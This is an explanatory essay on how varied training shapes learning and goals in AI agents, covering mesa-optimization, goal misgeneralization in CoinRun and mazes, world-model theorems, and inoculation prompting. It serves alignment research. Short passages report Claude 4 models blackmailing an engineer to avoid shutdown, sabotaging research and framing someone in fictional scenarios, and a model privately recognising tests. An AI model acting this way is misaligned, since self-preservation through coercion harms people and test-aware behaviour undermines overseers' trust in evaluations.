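Selection can favour learning only if the networks differ in how well they learn and their copies inherit the difference. Copied weights can pass on an inner-loop learner, and copied hyperparameters can pass on settings that make a network easier to train. But if every network lacks a memory, ranking them cannot produce one. The population must also be large enough to keep its variety. Jaderberg and colleagues found that results were erratic and often poorer with ten networks or fewer, while 20 to 40 gave consistent gains.

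The timing of the ranking matters as much. Suppose the floor changes every 50 million steps, and each change drops two walking networks to a score of 20. One recovers to 75 within 10 million steps and stays there, while the other takes 40 million steps but reaches 80. Ranking them just before the next change keeps the slower learner, and ranking them 10 million steps after a change keeps the faster one. The earlier ranking favours inner-loop learning if the weights are frozen during those 10 million steps, or networks that are easy to retrain if training continues.

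Even at the 10-million-step mark, a fixed, cautious gait that scored 76 on every floor would beat both networks. Selecting for learning therefore requires either changes that no fixed policy handles well, as when food turned to poison, or a ranking that compares how much networks improve from the same score, as FIRE PBT does.

Selection also needs many environmental changes, since a network may do well after one change only because the new floor happens to suit it. Dalibard and Jaderberg's walking robots trained for 6 billion steps and competed every 60 million, allowing about 100 rounds of copying. If the floor had changed every ten rounds, the population would have gone through only about ten changes, whereas the bacteria that evolved a precise switch went through dozens.

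## Judging whether an adaptive learner pursues goals

The agents that Bocchese and colleagues evolved to tell food from poison appeared to want food. But the grid controller may only have switched between chasing objects and turning in circles, depending on one memory cell. Such an agent adapts without predicting the results of its movements. Another agent might behave the same way because it predicts where several routes would lead and takes the one with the most food.

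Evidence that a system adapts therefore does not show that it pursues a goal. The difference matters most in new situations, because a planner can find ways to reach an outcome even if those ways never came up in training. That outcome may also differ from the one its designers intended, a problem called goal misgeneralization.

### Why varied training might produce a planner

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimizer that searches over a network's weights. If the network it produces is also an optimizer, that network is called a mesa-optimizer. The definition depends on what happens inside the system, not on its results.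 A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because the person who designed it did the searching.

Their main argument concerns diverse environments. They assume that acting well in any situation takes a certain amount of optimization, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of options. The outer loop can do this work in advance by tuning the network's responses, or the trained network can do it on the spot. Suppose that training can supply P bits and that the environment contains N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Producing a network that can do x bits of optimization for itself uses up f(x) of training's bits, and the rest is spread over the N situations. Each situation then receives

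(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total, and the model assumes that training picks the x that makes this largest. To see how it behaves, let P be 100 and f(x) be x² (these values are only for illustration).

| Different policies needed, N | Bits from the network's own search, x | Bits from tuning, per situation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 99.75 | 100.25 |
| 4 | 2 | 24 | 26 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
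| 20 or more | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Training prepares nearly everything in advance when one policy is enough, but when 20 different policies are needed, each gets so little tuning that training improves only the learner's ability to search.

Limited capacity might have a similar effect. A list of every turn through a very long maze takes more space than a general procedure for solving mazes, so pressure towards compact networks could favour the procedure even if training contained only one maze. Hubinger and colleagues also expect memory to favour search, because it lets a network store intermediate results, but they expect pressure for quick answers to discourage search. Gradient descent must also reach a planner through small changes that mostly improve the score, which may be difficult if a partly formed planner is useless.

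Hubinger and colleagues describe their formula as a toy model with many questionable assumptions. They assume that N counts the policies needed, which may be far fewer than the environments. If the same cautious gait suits a thousand different floors, N is 1. Even when each task needs a different answer, a general method may not involve search. The regression networks that behaved like ridge regression could handle any new task in their family, and a network can calculate the ridge regression formula without comparing candidate answers.

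### Do meta-learners search?

Hubinger and colleagues thought that two early inner-loop learners came closest to mesa-optimizers among the systems of their time. These networks, one by Duan and colleagues and the other by Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, learned to solve bandit problems with their weights frozen. In 2020 a post on the forum LessWrong drew wider attention to the idea. It reported that Matthew Botvinick, a neuroscientist and one of Wang's co-authors, thought a second learning algorithm emerges in the activity of a recurrent network when reinforcement learning trains it on a series of related tasks. Readers disagreed about whether this was mesa-optimization.

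One reason to think the frozen network pursues goals is that it explores an unfamiliar task, works out which actions are rewarded and then exploits them. A reinforcement-learning algorithm does the same, and reinforcement-learning algorithms are optimizers. However, an inner-loop learner may neither search nor represent an objective. For example, the rule "usually pull the arm with the highest average reward so far, and occasionally try the other" finds the better arm in most episodes without ever comparing plans. Duan and colleagues had also designed their training to produce an inner-loop learner, so its emergence was less spontaneous than it may sound.

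Mikulik and colleagues trained ten recurrent networks on each of ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, all simple enough for the Bayesian solution to be known. They found that the trained agents' behaviour closely matched the Bayesian optimum, and they also examined the agents' internal workings.

They compared the internal workings of the network and the Bayesian agent by treating both as state machines, devices whose memory changes with each observation and determines what they do next. They trained a small translator to convert one machine's memory states into the other's, then checked whether the translated states led to the same outputs. Translation from the network to the Bayesian agent worked well, but translation in the other direction sometimes failed, probably because the network stores irrelevant details. For example, a Bayesian predictor of coin tosses stores only the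 counts of heads and tails, but the network may also store the order of the tosses, which a translator cannot recover from the counts.

The comparison requires both the memory states and the outputs to match. On the bandits, the memory states of untrained networks were often about as easy to match as those of trained networks. A large random network tends to keep a distinct trace of every history, from which a translator can recover almost anything.

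These results are strong evidence that the trained networks keep track of the right information, but they don't show whether the networks search. In a bandit task where each pull either succeeds or fails, the best strategy needs only each arm's count of successes and failures. Mikulik and colleagues computed their Bayesian benchmark from values worked out in advance for each pair of counts. The tasks are too easy to require more than this, so a trained network could do something similar, with the outer loop having done all the searching.

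An agent's apparent preferences can also come from the training procedure. An ordinary Bayes-optimal agent is indifferent to risk because it maximizes only its average reward. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes changes to meta-training that produced some agents that were sensitive to risk and others that acted differently when they lacked knowledge. A robot that becomes cautious on an unfamiliar floor may therefore have learned that response without weighing the consequences of a fall.

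### Plans inside trained networks

The evidence of planning is better in agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers trained these agents with model-free reinforcement learning, which supplies neither a model of the game nor a planning procedure. In 2025, Bush and colleagues decoded an agent's intended moves and pushes from its internal activity, then changed its behaviour by editing that activity. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes the mechanism a recurrent network uses to plan in the same game.

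This is much closer to what Hubinger and colleagues had in mind than a bandit learner is. Sokoban also suits their argument because different levels need different sequences of moves. But a network could build routes to the targets without scoring them against a separate objective. If its machinery can only extend paths towards Sokoban targets, the "goal" is built into the planning procedure, which may be of no use to the network in other tasks. Researchers could test whether the variety of levels produced the planning by comparing equally skilled agents trained on few levels and on many.

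### Human evolution as a guide

Hubinger and colleagues use human evolution to illustrate a mesa-optimizer whose objective differs from its outer loop's. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, but it produced brains that plan for other goals, so people may decide not to have children. Some writers go further and predict a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's inner learning suddenly outpaces the training that created it, as human culture outpaced evolution.

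Pope thinks the human case had a specific cause that AI training lacks. He estimates that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one adjustment per generation. Death erases what a brain has learned, but human culture began to preserve some of it. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, he estimates, culture would still accumulate information about 100,000 times faster than genes. AI developers do not lose learning on that scale, because they put most of their computing power into training one large model whose weights retain the results.

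Pope separately argues that ancient and modern humans are more like two training runs on different data than one system that trained in the ancestral environment and then met a new one, because each brain learns afresh from its own surroundings. In his view, the differences in their behaviour therefore provide little evidence about whether a trained AI system will keep its goals when conditions change.

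Critics of Pope's history point out that animals already passed on information through imitation, parental teaching and other channels, so a blocked channel may not have been what held them back. Culture may instead have started a new evolutionary search, in which ideas competed and spread through many brains at once. If nobody knows which account is right, the critics say, Pope cannot rule out a similar jump in AI. They also argue that human history is still some evidence about AI even if the mechanisms differ. If humans had gained their abilities gradually and planned mainly for genetic fitness, people would reasonably worry less about AI, so the actual history should make them worry somewhat more.

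That last point is right, but one case with a disputed cause justifies only a small change of opinion. Pope's comparison of the two loops is more useful, because an engineer can apply it to a particular system. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent started afresh on each new task, so its inner loop had far less time to build up knowledge than a brain has. The resemblance to evolution would be closer if a system learned for months with its weights fixed and passed what it had learned to its successors.

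### What success under many conditions implies

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that if an agent keeps its regret (its shortfall from the best possible score) low under a large enough set of changes to its environment, it must have learned a causal model of that environment, meaning a model of which things affect which. This is close to what people hope repeated disruption will achieve. The theorem is informative only where different changes call for different behaviour. If one cautious gait were best on every floor, an agent could use it while knowing little about any of them.

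A later theorem is about pursuing many goals in one environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define a world model as an estimate of the probability P that taking a given action in one state leads to another. This is a narrow definition. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that the term also covers video generators, learned simulators and various other systems. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

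- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities never change.
- The agent observes the full state, receives its goal as an input and does not act at random.
- Goals consist of up to n steps to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences.
- For every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

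Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can then estimate P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof works by giving the agent choices between goals. Suppose a robot has a 30 per cent chance of slipping each time it steps onto a patch of ice. An experimenter has it step onto the ice ten times and choose one of two goals, slipping at most k times or slipping more than k times. Its first move commits it to one of them. When k is 2, slipping more than twice is more likely, at 62 per cent. When k is 3, slipping at most three times is more likely, at 65 per cent. A capable robot therefore switches from the second goal to the first when k rises from 2 to 3, and the experimenter can infer from this that the chance of slipping is about 0.3.

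For a transition with a probability of one half, the formula gives these limits.

| Steps in the longest goals, n | Shortfall from the best possible, δ | Largest error in P |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.07 |

The agent in the last row may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but it still needs an accurate model because its goals are so long. For rare events, however, the error can exceed the probability itself. If P is 0.01 and the other values are those of the second row, the error can be as large as 0.015, so the agent may have learned nothing about an event that happens once in a hundred tries. An engineer who adds rare disruptions therefore cannot infer from good general performance that the agent has learned about them.

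Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's last assumption. Even so, the recovered model was accurate on average, and its error shrank as the agents could handle longer goals, at about the rate the theorem predicts. They also proved that an agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action need not have a world model.

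The assumption that probabilities never change excludes most disruption, and a robot that has to find out what floor it is on doesn't observe the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the requirement of full observation and allows the agent to act at random. For random agents, the proof requires δ to be below one half and gives a less accurate estimate. The paper also shows that the agent has to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

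Coping with changes to the environment takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a stable one. Suppose frost and a cold floor always appear together. A robot can plan around them without knowing whether the cold causes the frost. Once someone installs a heater, the robot needs to know. This partly supports the idea that disruption teaches a system about causes, provided the system performs well under the changes and the changes cover the relevant variables.

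### Why a world model is not a goal

A world model describes what would happen if the agent took a given action, but it does not rank the outcomes. In the theorem of Richens and colleagues, the experimenter supplies the goal. A robot will use the same knowledge of ice to walk to its charger on one request and to the garden gate on another. Two robots with the same model could also seek opposite outcomes.

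The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan. Richens and colleagues state that they proved only that the policy contains the model's information. That information could be spread over thousands of trained responses that the agent never combines into a prediction, much as a bus timetable contains information about traffic without simulating it.

Planning derives an agent's policy from its environment and goal, while the theorem derives the environment from the policy and goal. An engineer who doesn't know the goal has to infer it from the environment and policy, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. Observing the agent in one environment is usually not enough to identify its goal. If a robot's charger is always in the east, the robot behaves the same whether it is seeking the charger or walking east.

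It is also too easy to find some goal that fits a learner's behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues observe that even a brick perfectly achieves the "objective" of doing what it does. Richens and colleagues similarly note that a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage can be used to assign beliefs and preferences even to an agent that acts at random. A goal is informative only if it predicts behaviour better than simpler explanations do.

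### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews several ways to measure goal-directedness. One, by MacDermott and colleagues, scores a proposed goal by how well it predicts what the agent does.

Suppose that a robot makes 100 moves on a grid, each in one of four directions, and that 80 of them take it towards its charger. Someone with no theory would give each direction a probability of 0.25. Someone who thinks that the robot seeks its charger gives 0.8 to the direction of the charger and splits the remaining 0.2 among the other three. The average improvement in prediction, in bits per move, is

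0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.25) + 0.2 × log₂(0.067/0.25) ≈ 0.96.

A robot that moved at random would score 0 at best, and one that always moved towards the charger could score 2. So far, the rule "the robot walks east" predicts the robot's moves just as well as the goal of reaching the charger. The experimenter then moves the charger to the west, and the robot makes 80 of its next 100 moves to the west and 10 to the east.

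| Explanation | Charger in the east | Charger in the west |
|---|---|---|
| The robot seeks its charger | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| The robot walks east | 0.96 | −1.55 |

The goal now predicts far better than the fixed direction does. But the robot may still be following a simple rule, such as turning towards the charger's signal. Blocking the direct route would be a harder test, because the robot would have to move away from the charger to reach it. Even a robot that passed might have learned a detour rule in training. The score measures how useful the goal is for prediction, but it does not show whether the robot is a mesa-optimizer.

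A low score can also reflect a lack of ability. Suppose a robot reaches its charger in 36 per cent of trials. If its legs are so weak that it could manage at most 40 per cent, that rate suggests that it is trying hard, but if it could manage 90 per cent, the same rate suggests that it is doing something else. Everitt and colleagues therefore measure goal-directedness relative to the abilities that a task needs. Arghal and colleagues report that, in language models, Everitt and colleagues found goal-directedness to be consistent across tasks and distinct from performance.

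*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticizes behaviour-based measures, which have problems when goals are vague or incompletely specified, when the agent is uncertain, or when several agents interact. Uncertainty is a particular problem with adaptive learners. A robot that walks away from its charger may be indifferent to it, testing the ground, or looking for the charger in the wrong place. Examining the robot's memory can help distinguish these cases.

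### A language model in a maze

Arghal and colleagues studied both the behaviour and the internals of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. In the behavioural tests, the model received a whole grid as text and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, and the model moved optimally 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest and 78.7 per cent on the largest. Rotating, reflecting or transposing a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which is evidence against a fixed preference for certain directions.

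Some grids also contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every trial. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of trials, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. When one of two equally short routes contained a useless key, it picked up the key 67 per cent of the time. Assuming that the model is trying to reach the goal square therefore predicts most of its behaviour, but adding a tendency to move towards keys improves the prediction. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

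They then trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstruction was right for about 70 per cent of squares. It placed the agent and the goal roughly where they were but often missed walls. They could then check whether a mistaken move would have been right on the map the model seemed to have.

| Grids | Moves optimal on the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes that were optimal on the decoded map |
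|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| Mazes with no loops | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Averaged over the grid sizes, 58 per cent of mistakes made sense on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The idea is sound, but the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. With only four possible moves, some mistakes will fit an imprecise map by chance. If the decoded map guided the model, it should also predict the model's moves better than the real grid does, but it usually predicted them slightly worse. The fit improved when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this also makes more moves count as correct.

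Another probe tried to predict the model's next ten moves together from its internal activity. It named the next move correctly 66 per cent of the time after the model had reasoned about the task, compared with 42 per cent before. But it got all of the next five moves right more often using activity from before the reasoning, at 7.3 per cent. Random guessing would do so about 0.1 per cent of the time, but that is easy to beat because a route often continues in a straight line. The model may have a rough plan, and reasoning may make the next move clearer but later ones less clear.

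As with the robot hand, a successful probe does not show that the system uses the information. When Arghal and colleagues replaced activity in single layers at the positions they had probed, the model's choices did not change. The choices changed only when they replaced activity in all the layers at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it answers. The edits that redirected the Sokoban agent are therefore stronger evidence that a system uses a plan than anything found in the language model.

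The maze experiment also gave the model little need to adapt, because it could see the whole maze from the start. Arghal and colleagues chose this design because language models did badly on partly hidden grids, where poor exploration would have been hard to distinguish from lack of a goal. They did not compare models with different training. To find out whether disruption makes systems more goal-directed, researchers could train one group of robots under constant conditions and another under repeated change, until both were equally good at reaching a charger. They would then freeze the weights, block the usual route and give the robots a few attempts at the new layout before comparing how well the charger's position predicted each group's moves. Without those attempts, researchers could mistake a difference in how fast the groups learned the layout for a difference in what they sought.

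## Choosing disruptions that shape goals

A schedule of disruption determines which features of the environment change during training and which stay the same. If one feature always accompanies the reward, an agent may learn to pursue that feature. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 generated levels. The obstacles varied, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged enemies competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

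The varied obstacles may have made this failure possible. An agent trained with too little variety tends to memorise moves, so it gets stuck in a new level. An agent needs varied training to become skilled enough to pursue the wrong goal, which is why Langosco and colleagues list diverse training among the preconditions for goal misgeneralization.

Varying the coin's position did help. The researchers trained new agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Doing this in 2 per cent of levels greatly improved the results, and doing it in more levels improved them further.

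An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so these tests need a baseline. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper named after the game, an agent trained with the coin always at the end collected a moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

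The coin may not have to appear everywhere in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a level also collected coins in the rest of it. The paper's maze experiments needed more variation. A mouse trained to find cheese within a region in the upper right corner kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

### Varying what merely accompanies the goal

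These results suggest designing disruptions by listing the features that coincide with the reward and varying each one separately, while keeping the reward tied to the intended goal. In CoinRun, this means moving the coin away from the end of the level and rewarding the agent only for collecting it.

The accompanying feature can also be a colour. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Nothing in training had indicated whether the goal was the colour or the shape, so a developer who wanted the agent to seek lines would have needed to vary their colour.

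An agent can also learn to treat a useful step towards its goal as a goal in itself. One game rewarded agents only for opening chests, each of which required a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Here the developer needs to vary how scarce keys are during training.

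It is difficult to list every feature that training should vary, because even careful study of an agent can suggest the wrong one. In CoinRun, the value function predicted the most reward beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there, which suggested that the agent was seeking the wall. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent walked through it and kept going right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. Varying only the wall during training would not have changed the agent's habit of moving right.

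### Using regret to find the exceptions

A regret-based curriculum, which favours levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, may find important variations that nobody has listed. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues studied this with proofs and experiments in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the unintended goal perfectly and still do badly at the intended one, as in a maze where the cheese is not in its usual corner.

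Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and 1 per cent of training levels are distinguishing. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 point on each of those levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most 0.01. If training stops once its average score is within 0.02 of the best possible, this mouse passes. The proof shows that such a policy can pass, but not that training will find it.

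If an adversary chooses the levels that give the mouse the most regret, it can choose mazes with the cheese elsewhere every time, and the mouse's average loss rises to as much as 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy within 0.02 of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within 0.02 of the best possible score on any mixture of the available levels.

They then compared random sampling with regret-based selection in three gridworlds, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

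| Environment | Share needed with random sampling | Result with regret-based selection |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese usually in the corner | About 10% | Every method succeeded at 1%, and some at lower shares |
| Cheese usually on a dish | About 1% | Succeeded at smaller shares |
| Keys and chests | About 10% | Depended heavily on how well the method estimated regret |

The 2 per cent that helped so much in CoinRun is therefore not a safe figure for other environments.

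The last row reflects a practical weakness in the usual estimate of regret, which subtracts the agent's current score on a level from its best score so far on that level. If chests are rare and the agent has never done well on a level, the estimate is too low. In that case, the most flexible selection method did worse than random sampling. With exact regret, the same method succeeded at every share above zero in all three environments. But calculating exact regret required solving each maze with a separate algorithm, and most robot tasks can't be solved that way.

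Selection also requires a source of distinguishing levels. If the training supply never contains a level with the cheese displaced, a method that only replays levels from that supply cannot find one, but a method that edits levels can create one if its edits can move the cheese. The reward must also be correct in these unusual levels, where a designer is most likely to have overlooked something.

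None of the agents in these experiments, or in those of Langosco and colleagues, had a memory. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about inner-loop learners, whose apparent goals could change with recent experience. After finding the cheese in the corner twenty times in a row, such an agent may start ignoring cheese elsewhere, even though it behaved correctly at the start of the session.

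### Behaviour that depends on the regime

Moving the coin works because the agent then needs a single rule that works on every level. If parts of training reward different behaviour and are easy to tell apart, the agent may learn a conditional policy instead. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* implies that a language model could develop such a policy when developers alternate between training it to imitate good conversations and rewarding it for success at tasks. The model might then behave well in situations that resemble the conversations and chase rewards elsewhere.

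Evidence of a similar gap comes from Anthropic's Claude 4 language models, which sometimes misbehaved badly in fictional scenarios, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to gaps in safety training. Nearly all of that training had consisted of chats, while the scenarios required the model to act through software tools. The model also misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, although the name should make no difference.

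A model can also recognise a test as a distinct regime. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translated a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases where this activity indicated that the model believed it was being tested, although the model did not say so. Good behaviour in those cases is weaker evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

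### Labelling unwanted behaviour during training

Developers can also deliberately create a recognisable regime to contain a trait they do not want. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to the start of the training examples, then remove the instruction when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the language model GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an instruction, the model learned both habits. When they began each training example by telling the model that it always speaks Spanish, the trained model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals.

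The same method also helped with a more serious problem. Training a model to write insecure code can make it broadly misaligned, for example more likely to promote anti-human views. Adding an instruction that described the model as a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced this broader misalignment, although the model still wrote insecure code.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the trait less surprising. Suppose a model answers in Spanish 1 per cent of the time by default and 99 per cent of the time when told to. The loss on the choice of Spanish, −log of its probability, is about 4.6 without the instruction and 0.01 with it. With so little loss to reduce, training should change the model's general behaviour little. A similarly worded instruction that did not mention the flawed code had no protective effect, which supports this explanation.

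The method has limits:

- The developer must know what to describe. When the researchers hid insecure code behind a trigger phrase, an instruction that mentioned "an unusual token" worked without naming the phrase. Instructions that did not mention a trigger at all worked much less well.
- The trait can remain within reach. Telling an inoculated model that it writes insecure code could still bring out the wider misalignment, although training had never used that instruction.
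- The instruction can be too strong. A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), describes a case where the instruction called for more of a trait than the training examples contained. Training then pushed the model away from the trait.

The blog post on conditional policies explains inoculation differently. If a developer asks for code that only passes the given tests, writing such code is obedient, so it no longer conflicts with the helpful behaviour that other training rewards. On this view, inoculation removes the need for a split between regimes. But certain instructions still bring out the unwanted trait, which suggests that some of the split remains.

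### Training on reasons as well as behaviour

Kutasov and colleagues compared several ways to correct the behaviour behind the blackmail. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three fictional scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in scenarios like the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
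| Similar scenarios, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

In the last row, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so this training resembles the test much less than the others do. It used about 1/28 as much text as the training in the row above and led to the best overall behaviour in a separate audit. Training on scenarios like the test improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour in held-out audits. A developer who relied on the test would have lost a sign of the problem without fixing it.

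But distance from the test explains only part of the result. In a final stage, Claude rewrote each response in the advice data to fit Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the model should behave and why. Without that stage, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent, so changing the situation achieved little without good responses to learn from.

Another experiment resembles domain randomization more closely. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of software tools and more varied background instructions to existing chat exercises. The user's request stayed the same, and the tools were of no use in answering it. Behaviour in the blackmail-style scenarios still improved faster, by a small but significant amount. This fits the rule from CoinRun, since the presence of tools should not affect whether the model behaves well.

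In December, Anthropic's interpretability team was less optimistic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By contrast, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, used AI agents to develop training methods against ten known failures, such as deception, and the best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in longer audits and on larger models. All ten failures had public benchmarks, so the result is less informative about failures that nobody has yet learned to measure.

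### Reviewing an invented training run

Suppose that a company trains a four-legged robot in a simulator to carry parcels to a beacon. All the details and numbers in this example are invented. The robot scores up to 1 point per delivery, and training ends when its average is within 0.02 of the best possible. The schedule looks varied:

- Floor friction changes about every 250 steps, and the weight of the parcel changes with each delivery.
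- The robot trains in offices for a third of the run, then in warehouses, then in hospitals.
- The beacon stands beside the exit in 99.5 per cent of levels.
- The robot loses points for passing too close to people, but only in hospitals, which all have white floors.
- Its memory holds the last 100 steps and is empty at the start of each delivery.

The engineer first estimates what each change rewards. A trial controller that receives the true friction scores 0.95, while one with no memory and no friction reading scores 0.80, so learning about friction could improve the score. For the parcel's weight, the two scores are 0.93 and 0.92, so a fixed gait is probably good enough. After each change of friction, the memory contains some readings from the old floor for up to 100 of the next 250 steps, so training should also reward learning to ignore them.

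The beacon is a bigger concern. A robot that always walks to the exit loses at most 1 point in 0.5 per cent of levels, or 0.005 on average, well within the margin of 0.02, so the schedule won't reliably teach the robot to seek the beacon. If the beacon were away from the exit in 10 per cent of levels, a robot that ignored it would lose up to 0.1 on average and fail. But a robot that ignored the beacon in only a fifth of those levels could still pass, because 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.

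The effect of the penalty for crowding people is harder to predict. Hospitals come last in the schedule, so the robot may end up careful everywhere. But if the engineer mixes the buildings together to protect plasticity, careful behaviour will avoid the penalty on the hospitals' white floors and waste time on other floors. The robot could then learn to be careful only on white floors, unless the penalty applies in every building.

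The engineer then tests these predictions. The robot's weights stay frozen in every test except the one for plasticity.

| Test | Expected reading | Reading that would change the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Wipe the memory on an unchanged icy floor | More slips, then recovery | No effect, which suggests a fixed policy |
| Move the beacon, then repeat with it invisible | Robot reaches the spot in 34% and 31% of trials | 85% and 31%, which suggests that it seeks the beacon |
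| Swap the floor colours of offices and hospitals | Careful around people everywhere | Careful only on white floors, which suggests a conditional policy |
| Train copies on an unrelated prediction task after each type of building | Final loss similar to that of fresh networks | Clearly higher loss, which indicates plasticity loss |
| Lock a leg joint, which never happened in training | Gait improves during the delivery | No improvement, which suggests that it adapts only to familiar changes |

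With 200 trials of each kind, chance could easily produce the 3-point gap in the beacon test. If the robot's memory will last from one delivery to the next, the engineer should also repeat the test after a long series of deliveries to the exit, because the robot could pick up a habit in use that the first test would miss.

If the readings are as expected, the robot adapts to friction but probably walks to exits instead of beacons. The engineer then has several options, some with stronger evidence than others.

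| Choice | Recommendation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Where to put the beacon | Away from the exit in at least 10% of levels, then test again | Experiments in games and small mazes; the share a robot needs is unknown |
| Which levels to repeat | Those with high regret, if levels with a moved beacon become more common as a result | Proof and experiments, but estimates of regret can mislead |
| When to penalise crowding | In every building, with floor colours that vary independently | Mainly argument; the experiment with unused tools gives some support |
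| How to order the buildings | Mix all three, or move between them gradually | Experiments on plasticity, in much simpler tasks |
| How often to change friction | Keep the interval of about 250 steps | Arithmetic, supported by experiments on bandits and gridworlds |
| How long memory should last | Keep 100 steps for friction; keep memory between deliveries if the robot must learn from falls | Experiments with simulated agents; the risk of learning a bad habit rests on argument |
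| What to keep out of training | Locked joints, and one type of building from a different generator | Mainly argument; Anthropic's held-out audits show the value of separate tests |

The held-out disruptions have to stay out of training to remain useful as tests. If the robot falls whenever a joint locks, the obvious response is to add locked joints to training. That may be the right decision for the product, but success with a locked joint will then be weak evidence that the robot can handle unfamiliar damage. The engineer will need a new test, perhaps with a foot that has lost its grip.
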